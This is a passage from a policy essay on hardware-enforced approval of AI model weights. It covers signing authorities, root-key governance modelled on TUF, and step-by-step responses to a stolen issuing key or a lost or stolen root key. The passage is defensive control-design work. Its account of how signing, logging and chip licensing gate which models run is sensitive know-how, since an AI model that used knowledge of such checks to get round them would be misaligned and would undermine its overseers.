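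Customers could also replace a WoSign or Entrust certificate with one from any of dozens of competitors, often on the same day. DigiCert took over Symantec's customers, Sectigo later bought Entrust's public certificate business, and eMudhra offered its customers certificates from Sectigo. Even with these alternatives, browsers took more than a year to remove the large authorities completely. If one authority approved all model weights, removing it would leave nobody to approve a replacement model or a security fix.

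The chip maker could play the browser maker's role by controlling which authorities the chip accepts. It has the technical means, but commercial conflicts and government pressure make it a doubtful choice both to sign weights and to judge other signers. If the chip maker is itself the signing authority, nobody can remove it.

An accused approver should not be able to veto its own expulsion, but three allied states should not be able to expel a rival for refusing to approve their models. In a group of five, requiring the other four to agree would make an unfair expulsion harder, though it would also let one ally protect a dishonest member.

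A third arrangement, based on TUF, would have the holders of the root keys decide who may approve models but never approve any themselves. They could commission audits, hear complaints and publish the reasons for their decisions, as browser makers do. To be independent, they would need funding that did not come from approvals and would have to answer to more than one government.

The root-key holders would also need an alternative authority ready to start work. Chips could hold its public key in an inactive slot, and it could receive a copy of every test report and decision. If it handled, say, a tenth of applications in normal times, its staff would have practice before an emergency. Developers might object to paying for two authorities. But with only one, the root-key holders would have to either tolerate its faults or stop all new approvals, and they would probably tolerate even serious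 faults.

### Responding to a stolen issuing key

This example assumes that chips require proof that each approval is in a public log and that they need a new licence every seven days. Each licence can include a list of withdrawn approvals or an order to retire a key. An issuing key has signed log entries 2,281 to 2,420. On a Monday morning, a monitor finds that entry 2,417 does not match any decision by the regulator.

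All the target times below are illustrative and run from that discovery.

| Step | Owner | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt signing and block the key at the log | Signing operator and log operators | 1 hour |
| 2. Warn approvers, chip makers and data centres | Authority's incident manager | 4 hours |
| 3. Find the last trustworthy log entry | Outside investigators | 24 hours |
| 4. Retire the key and certify a new one | Root-key holders | 3 days |
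| 5. Re-sign genuine approvals | Regulator checks, signing operator signs | 4 days |
| 6. Update all chips | Chip makers and data-centre operators | 11 days |
| 7. Publish a full report | Authority, with an independent reviewer | 60 days |

To halt signing, the operator disconnects the signing machines but leaves them switched on so that investigators can examine their memory. It also tells the log operators to refuse any new entry signed with the key. Blocking new entries is the most useful action of the first day, because even a chip with no network connection will reject an approval without a log proof. The thief can then use only false approvals that are already in the log. The authority immediately adds entry 2,417 to the list of withdrawn approvals, using the separate key for that list.

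To find the last log entry they can trust, investigators compare the log with the regulator's decisions and with the operator's record of when staff activated the HSM, which is kept on another machine. If everything agrees up to entry 2,388, but the HSM was then active for 20 minutes without a planned session, entry 2,388 is the last one they can trust. If they are unsure, they should choose an earlier entry, because it is better to re-sign a few genuine approvals unnecessarily than to risk leaving a false one in use.

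This leaves 108 trustworthy approvals and 32 doubtful ones. Of the 32, investigators match 29 to decisions with the same hash and conditions. The other three, including entry 2,417, are false, and the authority adds the two newly found ones to the withdrawn list.

To retire the stolen key, the root-key holders meet and sign an order for chips to reject anything signed with it after entry 2,388. They also certify a new issuing key, which the operator creates on a different HSM in case the thief still has access to the first. Three days is realistic only if enough holders can travel at short notice, as IANA asks its volunteers to do.

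The authority first checks and re-signs the 29 genuine approvals issued after the cut-off, because they will stop working when chips receive the order. At ten minutes each, the checks take just under five hours. The authority can then re-sign the other 108 and later retire the old key completely. Checking 30,300 approvals by hand at the same rate would take 5,050 hours, so a scheme that covered fine-tuned versions would need to automate most of the comparison.

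**Update the chips.** From the fourth day, each licence comes bundled with the retirement order, the new key's certificate and the replacement approvals. The chip should install the approvals before it applies the order, so that genuine models keep running. A chip that renewed its licence just before the bundle was ready will receive the bundle on the eleventh day. After that, any chip that has not installed the bundle will have no valid licence.

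The authority should announce the theft within a day, even though it will not yet know how it happened. It should publish the hashes of all falsely approved weights as soon as it finds them, so that data-centre operators can search their storage for those weights. The full report can wait until investigators have closed the route the thief used. The authority should set money aside in advance so that developers whose models were stopped by mistake can claim compensation.

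The authority should rehearse the whole procedure at least once a year with a harmless test approval, including delivery to some chips that have no network connection. The rehearsal would show whether the right people still have their cards and telephone numbers, and whether the chips reject the old key.

### If the root key is lost

The plan depends on whether the root key is destroyed or stolen. If a fire destroys every copy and nobody has stolen one, the issuing keys are still safe, so signing can continue until their certificates expire. If the root key certifies them for a quarter at a time, the authority has up to three months to bring a spare root key into use. Without a spare, chips will stop accepting approvals once the certificates expire.

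A stolen root key is more urgent than a stolen issuing key, because the thief can create new issuing keys as well as false approvals. The response would differ in the following ways.

- The log operators block every certificate and approval that depends on the root key, apart from those on a list they have already checked.
- Investigators look for false issuing keys before they look for false approvals.
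- The holders of the remaining root keys sign a new root list, or the chips switch to a spare slot and burn the fuse for the stolen key.
- The authority certifies new issuing keys and re-signs every current approval.
- Chips in warehouses or under repair have to receive the new root list before they can run any model.

Under TUF with a 3-of-5 rule, the authority can routinely replace one stolen root key. If a thief has three root keys, or has the only one fixed in a chip with no spare, the authority cannot retire them, and the chips will keep accepting signatures made with them, as MSI's computers do.

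Two defences could still work if the designers had given them built-in keys that did not depend on the stolen root key. The log's witnesses could refuse to sign any history that contained the thief's approvals, and the licensing body could refuse licences to owners who could not show what their chips were running. If the root key had certified the witnesses and the licensing body too, the thief could replace both.

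Owners would eventually have to replace the chips. The authority could start with large data centres, where false approvals could do the most harm, and let small installations keep using their old chips with extra inspections. It would also have to decide who pays. If owners bore the whole cost, many would keep the old chips, so the authority or the chip maker should insure against the loss of a root key before the first chip ships.
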